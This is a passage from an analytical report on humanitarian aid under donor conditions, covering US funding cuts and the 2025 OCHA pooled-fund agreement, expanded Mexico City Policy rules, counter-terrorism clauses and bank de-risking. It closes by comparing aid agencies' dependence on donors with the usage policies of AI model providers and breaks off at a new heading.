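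OCHA's *Under fire and under pressure* counts only money for the UN's own appeals, to which US funding fell from $11 billion (45% of the total) in 2024 to $2.5 billion (21%) in 2025. OCHA took those figures in November, so late reports will have changed them slightly. The US share fell by more than half on either count.

OCHA also reports that the cuts affected more than 6,600 health facilities in 22 countries and forced a third of the facilities to suspend operations. In Somalia, more than 150 shut. In Afghanistan, about one million people were due to receive food during the 2025 lean season, down from 5.6 million a year earlier. In Yemen, the system that tracks displaced people stopped in March, so agencies could no longer track where people were moving. Worldwide, aid reached about 98 million people, 25 million fewer than in 2024.

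The United States was only partly responsible for the decline. Donors had already cut humanitarian aid by 11% in 2024, the largest fall on record until then, according to ALNAP (2025), a research network for the aid sector. Germany, France, Switzerland and Britain cut again in 2025. But the United States and Germany together accounted for nearly 90% of the money lost that year, according to Knowledge4Policy's *Global Humanitarian Assistance Report 2026* (2026), a European Commission page about ALNAP's latest report. Largely because of their cuts, a system serving more than a hundred million people shrank by a fifth.

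### Seventeen countries

On 29 December 2025 Lewin and Tom Fletcher, the head of OCHA, signed an agreement in Geneva in which the United States promised $2 billion for 17 countries and the Central Emergency Response Fund. The countries include Sudan, Ukraine, Syria, Haiti and the Democratic Republic of the Congo (Mishra, 2025, *UN, US sign $2 billion humanitarian funding agreement for 17 crisis-hit countries*). The money would go through the pooled funds that OCHA manages instead of hundreds of separate grants.

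US officials and InterAction describe the terms differently. In the transcript UNOG Newsroom published as *OCHA* (2025), Lewin told reporters that US money would sit in "a separate pocket", that the agreement let Washington set "policy limitations", and that it should advance the national interest. The U.S. State Department's *More Lives Saved for Fewer Taxpayer Dollars* (2025) promises "negative earmarks", or lists of things the money may not pay for, and warns that UN agencies must "adapt, shrink, or die". InterAction says that the agreement creates no power to earmark and that the United States doesn't direct funding at the project or country level.

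InterAction is probably right about projects, because the humanitarian coordinators still choose them. It seems wrong about countries, since Lewin and Fletcher both spoke of 17 countries that the United States had identified. According to *Further Details on US $2 billion contribution to UN Programs* (Murphy, 2026), the agreement is confidential, so outsiders can't read it to settle the question.

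OCHA had identified 28 crises and prioritized 21 of them, and Fletcher acknowledged that the US list was different. Lewin said the United States had looked for countries where its interests overlapped with the UN's projects, where need was great enough, and where the new money could readily replace its old grants. He left out Afghanistan and Yemen because US inspectors had found that aid there was reaching the Taliban and other groups that Washington classes as terrorist. When asked about Afghan clinics for mothers and babies that had closed for lack of funds, he said no US assistance to the country would continue for now. Gaza was missing too, but Lewin said the United States was handling it separately and had recently approved more than $300 million for UN agencies there.

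InterAction's February 2026 table of expected amounts gives a sense of the priorities. Sudan was to get $200 million, the most of any country. The Democratic Republic of the Congo was to get $150 million, the same as Guatemala, Honduras and El Salvador combined. Monitoring and other costs were set at $200 million, as much as Sudan was to get.

### Was it a good bargain?

The case for the agreement is that it provided a lot of aid quickly. OCHA says the money tripled the pooled funds available in the countries it covered, six of which had started the year with none. By its count, aid paid for with the $2 billion reached 14.4 million people in the first four months of 2026, including more than six million who received food. In May the United States added $1.8 billion, bringing the total to $3.8 billion (Mishra, 2026, *UN welcomes $1.8 billion US boost for humanitarian operations*). Fletcher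 had told the reporters in Geneva that a month earlier he would have expected nothing.

The 14.4 million is OCHA's own figure, and OCHA usually counts a person as reached if they received at least one kind of help. A family that got a single food parcel may therefore count the same as one fed all winter. But even if the figure is reduced substantially to allow for this, millions of people were better off.

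When Imogen Foulkes of the BBC asked how aid could stay neutral under such an arrangement, Lewin replied that the United States had hardly ever given unearmarked money, and that it was now setting conditions more precisely. The refugee agency's accounts support his first claim. A humanitarian coordinator who can move US money between a cholera outbreak and a flood within one country has more freedom than under the old project grants.

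That freedom applies only within a country, however. Humanitarian agencies are supposed to help the neediest first, and under this agreement they can do so within Sudan but not between Sudan and Yemen. Fletcher replied that donors have always had preferences about countries and that he would ask others to pay for the rest, but other donors were cutting aid too. In October 2026 his office released $160 million from UN funds for 12 neglected crises, including those in Afghanistan and Yemen, according to Global Issues' *‘Money alone won’t get us there’* (2026). The United States had set aside more than that for Sudan alone.

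The terms also changed who did the work. OCHA wrote special fast-track rules for the US money, limited it to people with the most severe needs and gave recipients a separate grant agreement. Recipients had six months to spend the money. *Who Should Run Pooled Funds?*, a New Humanitarian article reprinted by allAfrica, reports that UN agencies and international charities blamed this deadline for the dominance of large organisations, while others blamed slow vetting and lists of recipients drawn up in advance. *Cash-strapped UN agencies receive lion’s share of humanitarian pooled funds* (Usher, 2026) found that direct funding to local groups had plummeted. Recipients of the May money were given twelve months to spend it, and the UN has promised local organisations a larger share.

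OCHA, which used to coordinate agencies and assess needs, now also hands out a large part of the money. ICVA's *ALNAP launch event sessions of the Global Humanitarian Assistance (GHA) 2026 Report* (2026) summarises a July event where Anita Kattakhuzy of the NEAR Network, which represents local organisations, raised the concern that OCHA was becoming a gatekeeper.

Jeremy Konyndyk of Refugees International called the agreement "better than zero", but a catastrophe if no more money followed. More did follow, some of it outside OCHA. The State Department had said it expected all its money for UN humanitarian work to pass through the pooled funds eventually. But in June 2026 it gave more than $800 million directly to the World Food Programme and more than $218 million to UNICEF, the UN children's fund, according to Global Issues' *US makes $1 billion contribution to UN child rights and food agencies*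 (2026). The World Food Programme's share alone was meant to help 38 million people, and the agency could hardly refuse it. Yet an agency that had reorganised itself in the spring to compete for pooled money had prepared for a system that its largest donor was already bypassing.

### Rules that follow the organisation

Earmarks limit what an agency does with one donor's money. Three US rules that took effect on 26 February 2026 also govern, for many recipients, work that other donors pay for.

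These rules descend from the Mexico City Policy of 1984, under which foreign charities could receive US family planning money only if they promised not to provide or promote abortion as a method of family planning. Republican presidents have imposed the policy and Democratic ones have lifted it, so it has been in force for 23 of the past 42 years, according to *The Mexico City Policy* (2017, last updated February 2026) by KFF, an American health research organisation. President Trump extended it to most global health aid in 2017. The new version covers most non-military aid, including humanitarian aid, and adds bans on promoting "gender ideology" and "discriminatory equity ideology". The second ban concerns diversity programmes, and the rule describes the ideology as one that treats people as members of preferred or disfavoured groups. KFF estimates that up to $39.8 billion and almost 2,600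 direct recipients could be subject to the three rules.

How far the rules reach depends on who takes the money.

| Recipient | What it must accept | Work that other donors pay for |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign charity or international organisation, including UN agencies | no banned activity anywhere outside the United States, and no funding of other foreign or international groups that engage in one | covered |
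| US charity | no banned activity in US-funded programmes | may promote the banned subjects if it keeps that work physically and financially separate |
| Foreign government or state-owned body | limits on the use of US money, if the State Department chooses to impose them | not covered |

Suppose the United States pays a Kenyan charity to drill wells, and Sweden pays it to run a clinic where nurses tell women where they can get a legal abortion. If the charity accepts new US money for the wells, the nurses must stop giving that advice. The charity also may not pass Swedish money to another African group that campaigns for legal recognition of transgender people, because the ban on financial support covers funds from any source and for any purpose. An American charity with the same two projects could keep advising women with Swedish money if it used separate premises, staff and accounts. It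 is less clear whether it could also perform abortions with that money. KFF reads the rule as forbidding this, while Arnold & Porter's *State Department Issues Final Rule Implementing “Mexico City Policy”* (2026), a law firm's advice to clients, mentions only a ban on using US funds.

The abortion rule makes exceptions for rape, incest and danger to the woman's life, and it permits treatment of injuries from any abortion. The secretary of state can waive the terms for reasons of national security or foreign policy. The rules don't yet cover contracts, though the administration intends to extend them. Recipients must put the same terms into every grant they make with the money. The usual penalty for a breach is immediate termination of the award.

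A severe penalty and vague wording encourage over-compliance, in which organisations give up lawful work. For example, a women's employment project might break the diversity rule because it favours women, although the rule's definition of unlawful discrimination leaves out sex. A small charity without a lawyer may drop the project. *New US funding rules tie aid to abortion, gender ideology, DEI bans* (Saldinger, 2026) quotes Sarah Shaw of the charity MSI Reproductive Choices: "The safe position is to overimplement." Advocates have an interest in stressing this danger, but KFF's review of studies of the policy's earlier versions also found over-compliance, along with gaps in services and higher abortion rates.

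### Who can afford to refuse?

Few organisations have turned down such money. Under the first Trump administration, the terms applied to more than 1,300 health projects by late 2018, and US auditors found 54 cases in which charities declined them, giving up $153 million. That count somewhat understates refusals because it leaves out groups that never applied.

The best-known aid organisation to refuse donors' money is Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF), the medical charity. In June 2016 it announced that it would no longer take money from the European Union or its member states, in protest at their deal to return migrants from Greece to Turkey, which went ahead anyway. The EU and its members had given MSF about €56 million the year before, roughly 4% of its income of about €1.4 billion. Private donors were already paying for more than nine-tenths of its work.

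Today MSF gets about 98% of its money from private sources, mainly millions of individual supporters, and takes none from the US government. The US stop-work orders of 2025 therefore didn't close its clinics, but they still affected its patients, who also rely on clinics, laboratories and food programmes that the US had funded.

Private donors earmark too, but charities can more easily persuade them to lift the restrictions. After the Indian Ocean tsunami of December 2004, MSF soon had more money than it could use there. It stopped collecting for the disaster and asked donors to let it spend the surplus elsewhere, and nearly all agreed. No charity could get a government ministry to agree to that within weeks. Hardly any charity could do what MSF did, because MSF has spent half a century building a famous name in emergency medicine, a field that appeals to the public. A local group that registers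 births in a displacement camp doesn't have that fame or appeal. OCHA reports that the 2025 cuts disrupted at least 45% of the life-saving programmes that local charities ran in Mali.

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) gets more than four-fifths of its money from governments, and the United States has long been its largest donor. The ICRC negotiates with donors to protect its independence. It limits how tightly they may earmark their money, asks them to accept its standard reports and audits, and keeps what its staff see in prisons confidential, even from them. It can insist on these terms because governments at war want somebody trustworthy to visit their captured soldiers. The Geneva Conventions assign this task to the ICRC by name, and governments have no obvious substitute.

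Favourable terms with donors did not protect the ICRC's funding. In November 2025 it cut its 2026 budget by 17% and announced the loss of about 2,900 jobs. A donor that accepts all of an organisation's conditions can still give less the next year, and only an organisation with many donors or large reserves is safe against that. Most agencies have neither the ICRC's legal role nor MSF's supporters.

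### Donors and model providers compared

Once an aid agency finds a new donor, it can carry on much as before, apart from the paperwork, because a dollar from Washington and a euro from Stockholm buy the same flour. Changing AI models takes more work, because the agency has to check its translations again. The new model may handle a dialect worse than the old one did.

AI models are easier to replace than donors. When the United States cut its aid, other large donors were cutting theirs too, and a clinic in Somalia could not have raised $10 billion however well it prepared. A team that loses one AI model can usually open an account with another company the same afternoon. Most of the time it needs to switch goes into testing and adjustment, which it can do in advance.

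Unlike a grant recipient, an aid agency that buys from an AI provider can in principle withhold payment, though few agencies are large enough for that to matter. Technology companies also sometimes offer free credits, as AWS did to ReliefWeb. An agency that has built a service on such credits depends on their renewal, much as a grant recipient depends on a donor.

The State Department and AI model providers differ most in what they want. The State Department cares whether food goes to Sudan or Yemen, and whether a nurse in Nairobi mentions abortion. A model provider normally has no preference on either question and earns the same whatever the agency decides. There is therefore little reason to expect AI companies to start choosing which countries an agency serves, as Washington did in Geneva. They set rules for the use of their products, but mostly to prevent misuse or protect their business.

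The United States has shown in its aid rules that it will use funding for one of a recipient's activities to control the others, and in the June order against Anthropic that it can decide who may use an American model. It has not so far made access to a commercial model depend on how an aid agency behaves. Such a condition would be harder to escape than the one on grants, because an agency that paid its staff with Swedish money would still be bound by it if those staff used an American model.

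A single agency can also depend on both its donors and a model provider. US funding in 2026 came with short deadlines and extra quarterly reports, and earlier cuts had left agencies with fewer people to write them. An obvious response is to have a model do the drafting, as the Sudanese group quoted earlier already does, but then the grant depends on the model too.

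## Counter-terrorism clauses in aid contracts

Some donors also restrict whom an aid agency may deal with. A counter-terrorism clause in a grant requires the recipient to keep money and goods away from groups that a government or the UN has listed as terrorist, often by checking the names of its partners. Aid workers complain that these clauses also keep them away from people who need help, even where no rule forbids the work, though few object to the clauses' aim.

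### From the Security Council to a district

Suppose a European government gives an international charity money for rural clinics. The charity wants to open one in a district controlled by a listed armed group, which taxes lorries at a checkpoint and has put its own man in charge of the health office. The district is invented, but the rules that apply to it are real.

On 28 September 2001, after the September 11 attacks, the UN Security Council adopted resolution 1373, which obliges every member state to criminalize providing money or other resources to people who commit terrorist acts. An earlier treaty covered only people who knew or intended that their money would pay for an attack. Resolution 1373 requires no such intent, according to *Principles Under Pressure* (2018), a study commissioned by the Norwegian Refugee Council. Other resolutions, beginning in 1999, require states to freeze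 the assets of named groups and people.

Governments put these duties into national law, and some made their laws broader or listed additional groups. The United States makes it a crime, punishable by up to twenty years in prison, to give a listed foreign group "material support", which includes money, transport, training and expert advice, but not medicine. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), the Supreme Court ruled that the ban could cover even an American organisation's plan to teach the PKK, a listed Kurdish group, to settle disputes peacefully through international law. Anyone who knowingly helps a listed group can break the law, even if they don't want to further its violence. The organisation had sued in advance to find out whether its plan was legal, so the case involved no prosecution.

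The European government now writes its own duty into the grant. A toolkit from the Norwegian Refugee Council reprints donors' clauses with their names removed. One requires the charity to use all reasonable efforts to keep the money from supporting terrorist activity. The charity must also screen its partners to ensure that no money or goods reach, "directly or indirectly", anyone "associated with terrorism", in line with the EU's sanctions list. If it discovers any link with such a person or organisation, it must tell the donor immediately.

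The same clause obliges the charity to write the screening duty into its own contracts with partners, contractors and subcontractors, which lawyers call flow-down. The U.S. Department of State's *Standard Terms and Conditions for Federal Awards* (2024) also flow down to every organisation that receives part of the money, and the English version prevails over any translation. A local partner therefore often signs wording it did not help negotiate, in a language its director may not read well.

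Next, the charity screens the partner's directors and main suppliers by typing their names into a commercial database that compares them with sanctions lists. Some agencies check every contractor, including those too small for the donor's rules to cover, to avoid missing one by accident. For some American grants, the government has done the vetting itself. Under a USAID rule, an official told the recipient whether it was eligible, and the government decided how much of the reasoning to release.

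In the invented district, a database search finds nothing against the local partner, but the partner would need a permit from the health office, and its lorries would pay the checkpoint tax. The charity's lawyer can't rule out that the tax would count as indirect support, or that the health official is "associated with terrorism". Although nobody has prohibited the clinic, the country director moves it to a government-held town forty kilometres away, where fewer people lack a doctor.

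### What the words do

The phrase "directly or indirectly" extends the ban to money that reaches the group through others. It could cover the checkpoint tax, rent paid to a landlord who pays the group, or income tax on a nurse's salary. A group that governs a district takes a share of most business there, so on a strict reading almost any project could breach the ban.

*Safeguarding Humanitarian Action from the Unintended Effects of Sanctions* (Debarre, 2024), written for the International Peace Institute, a think tank, distinguishes two ways aid can benefit an armed group. Diversion happens when theft or interference keeps aid from the people it was meant for. Incidental benefits come from the predictable costs of working in a place, such as taxes and administrative fees. An agency can try to prevent diversion, but it can avoid incidental benefits only by staying away. A clause that bans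 indirect benefit doesn't distinguish between the two.

The phrase "associated with" extends the ban from people on a list to people who aren't. A computer can check names against a finite list, but nobody keeps a list of a fighter's cousins, or of teachers whose salaries an armed group pays. The European sample clause requires screening against the EU's list, which is manageable, but its duty to report "any link whatsoever" isn't tied to a list.

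Other words protect the agency. The Norwegian Refugee Council's *Reviewing counterterrorism clauses* tells staff to look for terms such as "knowingly", "intent" and "reasonableness". If a listed group steals a lorry, an agency that promised reasonable efforts can still have kept its promise, but one that promised to ensure that nothing reaches such a group has broken it.

Clearer drafting would not solve every problem, because a clear clause can still conflict with the principle that agencies help people according to need. One such clause in the toolkit, from the conflict in northeast Nigeria, requires the donor's written approval before an agency helps anyone it knows to be a former affiliate of Boko Haram or of the West African branch of Islamic State. Affiliates include people who may have been kidnapped, if the group held them for more than six months. An agency would therefore need a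 foreign donor's permission to help a woman it knew Boko Haram had held for seven months, but not to help her neighbour who was held for five.

In another sample clause, which USAID used, the recipient certifies that, to the best of its knowledge, it has given no material support to terrorists in the previous ten years and will not knowingly do so. Norwegian People's Aid signed it, and had also run a democracy project for young people in Gaza and a mine-clearing project in Iran without USAID money. A private citizen sued the charity under an American law against false claims for government money, and it settled for $2 million in 2018. The charity had believed that the certificate covered only countries where it used American funds. The settlement didn't decide what the clause means, but other agencies could see that misunderstanding it might be expensive.

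### What aid workers report

Most of the evidence on how such clauses affect aid comes from three studies. Mackintosh and Duplat (2013), in *Study of the Impact of Donor Counter-Terrorism Measures on Principled Humanitarian Action*, reviewed the laws of fifteen donor states and the European Union, and examined Somalia and the occupied Palestinian territory in detail. OCHA and the Norwegian Refugee Council commissioned the study, and dozens of legal experts and aid workers contributed, many anonymously. They described extra paperwork, trouble supporting people in areas where listed groups were active, and self-censorship, in which agencies dropped work without being told to.

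In a 2017 pilot survey by Harvard Law School, more than two-thirds of respondents indicated that counter-terrorism measures had "chilled or curtailed" their work, according to the Norwegian Refugee Council. For the council's own 2018 study, researchers interviewed 40 people, including aid workers, UN staff, donors and officials, and received 169 responses to an online questionnaire sent to UN agencies and charities. They did fieldwork in Iraq, Nigeria and Somalia, and visited Nairobi, where many organisations working on Somalia have offices.

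In the questionnaire, 78% of respondents said counter-terrorism rules directly affected their work or their organisation's. Of those, 71% (about 55% of all respondents) reported more administration. Some 46% said the rules gave no clear directions, and 40% said their organisation used an outside database to vet suppliers, staff or the people it helped.

The interviews suggest agencies concentrate in government-held areas, partly because they think work there is less likely to break the rules. In Afghanistan in 2018, the government controlled or influenced areas where about 65% of the population lived. One interviewee there said a huge percentage of organisations worked only on the government's side, while needs in other areas went unmet. Working on only one side also makes agencies look partisan to the other side.

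The United States listed the Somali armed group al-Shabaab as a terrorist organisation in 2008, and USAID stopped processing new grants for Somalia while it negotiated terms. In 2010 the Security Council exempted urgent aid from its Somalia sanctions. The exemption covered only the UN, its partners and a few others, and states didn't have to write it into their own laws. The United States had not done so by 2018. That year, some interviewees thought that agencies were no better placed to help people in al-Shabaab's strongholds than they had been during the 2011 famine. Even some organisations that the exemption covered were afraid to rely on it.

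The Norwegian Refugee Council treats agencies' continued absence after the exemption as evidence of self-censorship. But agencies might have stayed away because al-Shabaab was dangerous, in which case the sanctions were never the main obstacle. Interviewees also mentioned security, and some wondered whether agencies still judged the danger accurately after so long away. Fear of the sanctions and fear of al-Shabaab probably both mattered, and 40 interviews can't separate their effects.

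In Nigeria, donors' clauses had no reported effect. The government itself barred agencies from contact with Boko Haram, restricted travel outside the city of Maiduguri and accused those who tried to travel further of supporting terrorism. The researchers suggest the clauses caused no trouble because international agencies weren't trying to work in Boko Haram's areas.

Many agencies are afraid to ask what vague rules mean, which may make the vagueness matter more. An interviewee in Afghanistan described relations with donors as "don't ask, don't tell". Donors publicly urged agencies to work in hard-to-reach areas, though reaching them could involve dealing with the Taliban. In Somalia, agencies wanted the exemption to cover activities instead of particular organisations. Donors replied that other countries at war had no exemption and that the agencies shouldn't press for more. The agencies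 stopped asking, for fear of losing what they had. When donors' field staff asked their own headquarters, they got no answer or a very cautious one.

### How far to trust this evidence

All three studies depend on aid workers' accounts of their own work. People whom the rules have hurt are more likely to fill in a questionnaire about them, so the 78% may be a poor guide to the whole sector. Respondents also had an interest in the answer because agencies were lobbying for exemptions. The Norwegian Refugee Council, which commissioned one study and helped commission another, was among the lobbyists. Anonymity made people franker, but it also meant that outsiders could not check their accounts.

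A worker may also not know whether an agency avoided a district because of the clause, the danger, the cost of transport or habit, and a manager may prefer to blame a foreign law. But the surveys miss people who never considered working in a district because they assumed it was forbidden. Nobody has reported these figures for a comparable group of agencies without such clauses.

The studies show that agencies across several countries reported the same kinds of problem over five years, but not how many people went without aid as a result. To find that out, researchers would need maps of need and of where agencies were working, drawn before and after a government listed a group as terrorist.

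### Why banks refuse transfers

An aid agency can accept a clause, pass every check and still be unable to pay its staff, because banks must also obey sanctions and rules against money laundering and terrorist financing. In 2001 the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body that sets standards for combating these crimes, described non-profit organisations as particularly vulnerable to abuse by terrorists. Governments copied this into banking rules. The FATF dropped the description in 2016, but the Norwegian Refugee Council found in 2018 that access to banking had not improved.

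Most dollar transfers pass through the United States, so the US Treasury can penalise a payment between two foreign banks. A charity's account earns a bank little, while a violation could lead to a fine or the loss of the bank's American licence. Many banks have therefore closed charities' accounts or refused their transfers, a practice they call de-risking. The banks have no legal duty to warn the customer or explain the decision.

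Banks that keep such customers may ask for lists of aid recipients or the names of all donors. One Muslim charity told the Norwegian Refugee Council that it had to supply details of donors who had given five dollars or less, and that its bank still refused transfers to Syria, Iraq and Jordan. Devex's *Debanking has spurred armed groups to storm charities, says new report* describes a study in which 68% of the Muslim-led charities that responded reported difficulties opening bank accounts. One aid worker recalled that local suppliers in the Middle East whose payments were stuck came to a charity's offices and demanded their money at gunpoint.

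When banks refuse a transfer, agencies carry cash or use hawala, an informal network of brokers who take in money in one place and pay it out in another. Hawala is often reliable, but it can be expensive and, where no one regulates it, harder to trace. So a bank that refuses a transfer to protect itself against terrorist financing may increase the risk that terrorists get some of the money.

Keatinge and Keen (2017) found that humanitarian charities generally accepted the need for checks but often saw their banks' demands as disproportionate. Government donors, including Britain's aid ministry, were paying charities to work in dangerous places but seemed to have done little to help them deal with the banks.

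### Why donors insist

Armed groups do take aid. In 2010 a UN monitoring group estimated that up to half of the World Food Programme's food for Somalia was being diverted to corrupt contractors, local UN staff, militants and others. The agency disputed the figure. Al-Shabaab has a well-organised system of checkpoints and taxes. Washington gave diversion as its reason for leaving Afghanistan and Yemen out of its 2025 agreement. Aid can also free up a group's own money. A group that saves on clinics because a charity runs them can spend more on weapons. This argument influenced the Supreme Court in *Holder*.

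Donors also have to justify their grants to taxpayers, and resolution 1373 binds their governments. Agencies want to be trusted to manage the risk themselves, but they compete for grants, so they have a reason to play down losses. The "don't ask, don't tell" habit makes their assurances less persuasive.

Some critics want much stricter vetting, and they often cite World Vision, a Christian charity. In 2016 Israel accused its operations manager in Gaza, Mohammad el-Halabi, of sending the charity's money to Hamas. Australia suspended its funding, but its investigation found no evidence that government money had been diverted, and an audit that World Vision commissioned reportedly found no diversion either. An Israeli court convicted el-Halabi in 2022, relying partly on secret evidence, and World Vision continued to dispute the case. In *Two federal agencies routed taxpayer dollars to terror-linked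 charities, new reports find*, an article for the American site Just the News, Short (2026) objected that the State Department was still working with the charity on $2 billion of health aid.

There is too little public evidence to tell whether the conviction was right. If it was, a charity's ordinary controls failed to catch a senior employee. That would be a strong reason to improve audits and checks on spending, but a weaker reason to screen more names, because a database finds only people whom somebody has already listed or reported.

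### What changed the rules

Agencies have won some changes by negotiating wording. The Norwegian Refugee Council advises them to read every new agreement in full, because donors may change a clause without saying so or put it in an unexpected part of the contract. Agencies can consult other recipients, ask the donor what a phrase means, and propose different words. The council warns in its checklist that the donor may interpret the wording as strictly as possible. Negotiation probably helped soften the Boko Haram clause, which states that the agency never has to give the donor personal data about the people it helps.

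Agencies have had more success when they refused a condition together. Many will screen partners and suppliers but not final beneficiaries, the people who receive the aid. People on sanctions lists still need medical care when they are sick, and villagers may avoid a clinic that sends their names to a foreign government. Debarre writes that humanitarian organisations can't agree to such screening because it would violate their principles. A donor that could replace one agency can't easily replace all of them. In France, charities went to court over government guidelines that required screening in development projects, and in 2023 the country's highest administrative court struck the guidelines down.

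The largest change came from the Security Council, which adopted resolution 2664 on 9 December 2022 by fourteen votes to none, with one abstention. According to the *Res. 2664 Interpretive Note* (2023) by HLS PILAC, a Harvard Law School programme, states must permit the payments, goods and services needed to deliver humanitarian aid or meet basic human needs, and may not treat them as violations of the UN's asset freezes. The invented clinic's checkpoint tax would therefore not breach a UN asset freeze, provided that the tax was necessary to deliver the aid and the charity belonged to a protected category.

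The exemption covers the UN, international organisations, humanitarian bodies with observer status at the General Assembly, and government-funded charities that take part in UN-coordinated responses. Their staff, grantees and partners are also covered while they do that work. These organisations must make reasonable efforts to minimise any benefit to listed groups. The exemption applies only to asset freezes, so it doesn't change rules against money laundering or the American ban on material support. Grant agreements also stay the same until donors rewrite them.

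Several states feared that the exemption would help Islamic State and al-Qaida, so the Council first applied it to the sanctions on those groups for only two years. In December 2024 resolution 2761 removed the time limit (Global Observatory, *An Indefinite Humanitarian Carve-out for the ISIL/al-Qaida UN Sanctions Regime*, 2024). Debarre had found no reported evidence that the exemption increased diversion. This is encouraging, but the evidence is weak because the reports came largely from organisations that benefited from the exemption and from officials with limited access to the areas concerned.

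Some governments went further. The United States issued general licences, or standing permissions, across most of its sanctions programmes in December 2022. By late 2024 the EU had added exemptions to 34 of its 41 sanctions regimes. When the United States announced new sanctions on Yemen's Houthi movement in January 2024, it delayed their start by thirty days so that agencies, banks and shippers could prepare.

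### Have banks and donors followed?

In the months after resolution 2664, banks investigated the Norwegian Refugee Council's payments 40% less often. One agency in Yemen got blocked payments released quickly by explaining the resolution's exemption to the bank's head of compliance. But by November 2023 the Norwegian Refugee Council reported that de-risking had risen by 300%. Debarre, who reports both figures, attributes the rise to events outside the sector and to the practices of some correspondent banks, which handle transfers for other banks. The two figures may measure different things, so they can't be combined into a net change, but the later rise makes it hard to claim lasting progress.

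Some donors became more willing to pay for work in areas that listed groups control, and one organisation in the Sahel signed a grant that it thought would have been impossible without the exemption. Some development donors stopped requiring agencies to screen final beneficiaries. Others kept their old clauses. Debarre's findings come from interviews and round tables, and Ireland, which led the negotiations on the resolution with the United States, paid for the research.

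Later evidence is gloomier. In June 2025 the Norwegian Refugee Council's *Overcoming derisking of humanitarian payment channels* called de-risking an increasingly prominent problem. The Charity & Security Network's *Shadow Report Submission to Financial Action Task Force* gives the results of the advocacy group's survey of non-profits and financial institutions in November and December 2025. Of 20 non-profits, 15 had had transfers delayed or rejected since 2016, and seven had lost accounts or had assets frozen. Only three said that the American licences and guidance of 2022 and 2023 had improved their access to banking, and half were unsure whether anything had changed.

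The answers from the 11 banks and funders help to explain why. In the previous three years, five had declined to open new accounts for non-profits or to start new grants, and two had restored or expanded such relationships. Seven thought supervisors' expectations were excessive. One wrote that official guidance had become friendlier but that bank examiners, the officials who inspect banks, still objected when there was no risk. In one example, examiners questioned where a charity's money came from even though most of it came from the US government.

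The sample is tiny and the group behind it campaigns on the subject, so the percentages can't describe banks in general. But the examiners' behaviour is a plausible reason why a change in the law had so little effect. A US Treasury review in 2023 named profitability as the main reason for de-risking. The Charity & Security Network doubts this, partly because only one non-profit in its survey had heard that reason from a bank. But a bank probably wouldn't volunteer it, and seven of the 11 institutions mentioned the cost of compliance, which is largely the same concern.

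Since 2025 other American policies have had the opposite effect. The United States has added drug cartels to its terrorism lists, so charities that help migrants in parts of Latin America now face the same questions as those in Somalia. In October 2025 the Children's Investment Fund Foundation, one of the world's largest foundations, paused grants to American non-profits because US policy towards foreign funders was uncertain. The United States has also removed Hayat Tahrir al-Sham, which overthrew Syria's government in 2024, from its lists, according to the Charity & Security Network's *Bi-weekly Newsletter* (2026) of 3 September. An agency that had avoided the group's officials to protect its grants could now deal with the same officials much more freely.

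In June 2026 FATF (2026) added the humanitarian exemption to the standard on terrorism sanctions that it expects countries to follow. The change may matter more to banks than the UN resolutions did, because bank supervisors work to FATF standards. It is too early to judge its effect. On 3 December 2026 the Charity & Security Network wrote that humanitarian organisations still faced financial exclusion despite the resolutions and the new standard.

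### Why people do more than the rules require

Over-compliance can happen even when nobody in the chain is foolish or hostile to aid. Suppose the charity's lawyer thinks that paying the checkpoint tax has a 0.1% to 5% chance of breaching the clause, and that a breach would cost $40 million in grants. The expected loss is then between $40,000 and $2 million. If the clinic grant is worth $200,000, running the clinic is a sensible risk at the low estimate and a reckless one at the high estimate. The range is this wide because the clause is vague, and it matters because the penalty is so severe. A careful manager will use the high estimate and turn down the grant.

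With flow-down, every organisation in the chain makes this calculation. The clinic needs a donor, a charity, a local partner, a bank and a transport company to take part. If each is 90% likely to agree, and they decide independently, the chance that all five agree is 59%.

There is little pressure against being too cautious. A bank may be fined for passing a prohibited payment, but not for blocking a legitimate one. The patients who lose the clinic have no contract with any of the five parties, and the charity's accounts will show only a clinic in another town. Asking for clarification could narrow the range of interpretations, but a strict answer would forbid work that the agency might otherwise have risked.

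The same reasoning could apply to any contract with vague terms, a severe penalty and a flow-down duty, including an AI provider's terms of use. It also helps explain why the reforms have had mixed results. Refusing to screen final beneficiaries works because it removes the duty, so nobody has to estimate the risk. Resolution 2664 reduced the legal risk of a payment, but a bank employee who expects an examiner to object may still block it.

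## Conditions that model providers and their governments set

An aid agency that opens an account with an AI company accepts a contract it did not draft and probably could not change, often with wording that resembles a donor's contract. Governments also influence these contracts, because they regulate the companies and buy from them.

### What the contracts forbid

Anthropic's *Usage Policy* applies to anyone who sends text to its models, including people who use Claude through another company's software. The policy prohibits using Claude to develop weapons, break into computers, run disinformation campaigns or carry out certain kinds of surveillance, among other things. It allows some riskier uses under additional conditions. For example, if a model recommends whether someone should get public assistance or asylum, a qualified person must review the recommendation before anyone acts on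 it, and the applicant must be told that AI was involved.

Most aid work fits these rules easily. The review duty doesn't apply to internal research and summaries, which would include background reports like the Austrian Red Cross's. Where the law permits, an agency may also skip the review if the recommendation wholly favours the applicant. A model could then approve a family for assistance by itself, but a person would have to check a refusal or a reduced amount.

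The surveillance ban is harder to apply. It prohibits tracking people without their consent by monitoring their location, biometrics or movements, even using data collected earlier. A tracing service that matches photographs to find a missing refugee is looking for someone who has not consented. Anthropic surely doesn't want to stop that work, but the policy has no exception for it.

The policy also bans material support for organisations or individuals "associated with violent extremism, terrorism, or hateful behavior". Unlike the American criminal law on material support, it doesn't define the term, require that support be given knowingly, or make a humanitarian exception. It is therefore unclear whether the ban covers a request from the charity with the rural clinics for Claude to draft its permit application to the armed group's health office. The charity also can't look up which organisations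 count as associated with "hateful behavior", because no government lists groups on that basis.

The other two large providers have similar bans. OpenAI's usage policies of October 2025 forbid terrorism and violence, and also national security work that OpenAI has not approved. They require human review of high-stakes decisions in areas such as migration. Google's policy of December 2024 requires human supervision of automated decisions that could harm people's rights, for example in social welfare. Google allows exceptions where the public benefits substantially outweigh the harm. An aid agency has a good claim to such an exception, but Google decides whether to grant it.

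Anthropic sets a firmer limit for courts. Its policy bars Claude from making or suggesting decisions to investigate, charge or sentence anyone. A war crimes prosecutor could use Claude to summarise case law but not to recommend whom to charge, even if the court's own rules allowed it.

### Who decides that a customer broke the rules

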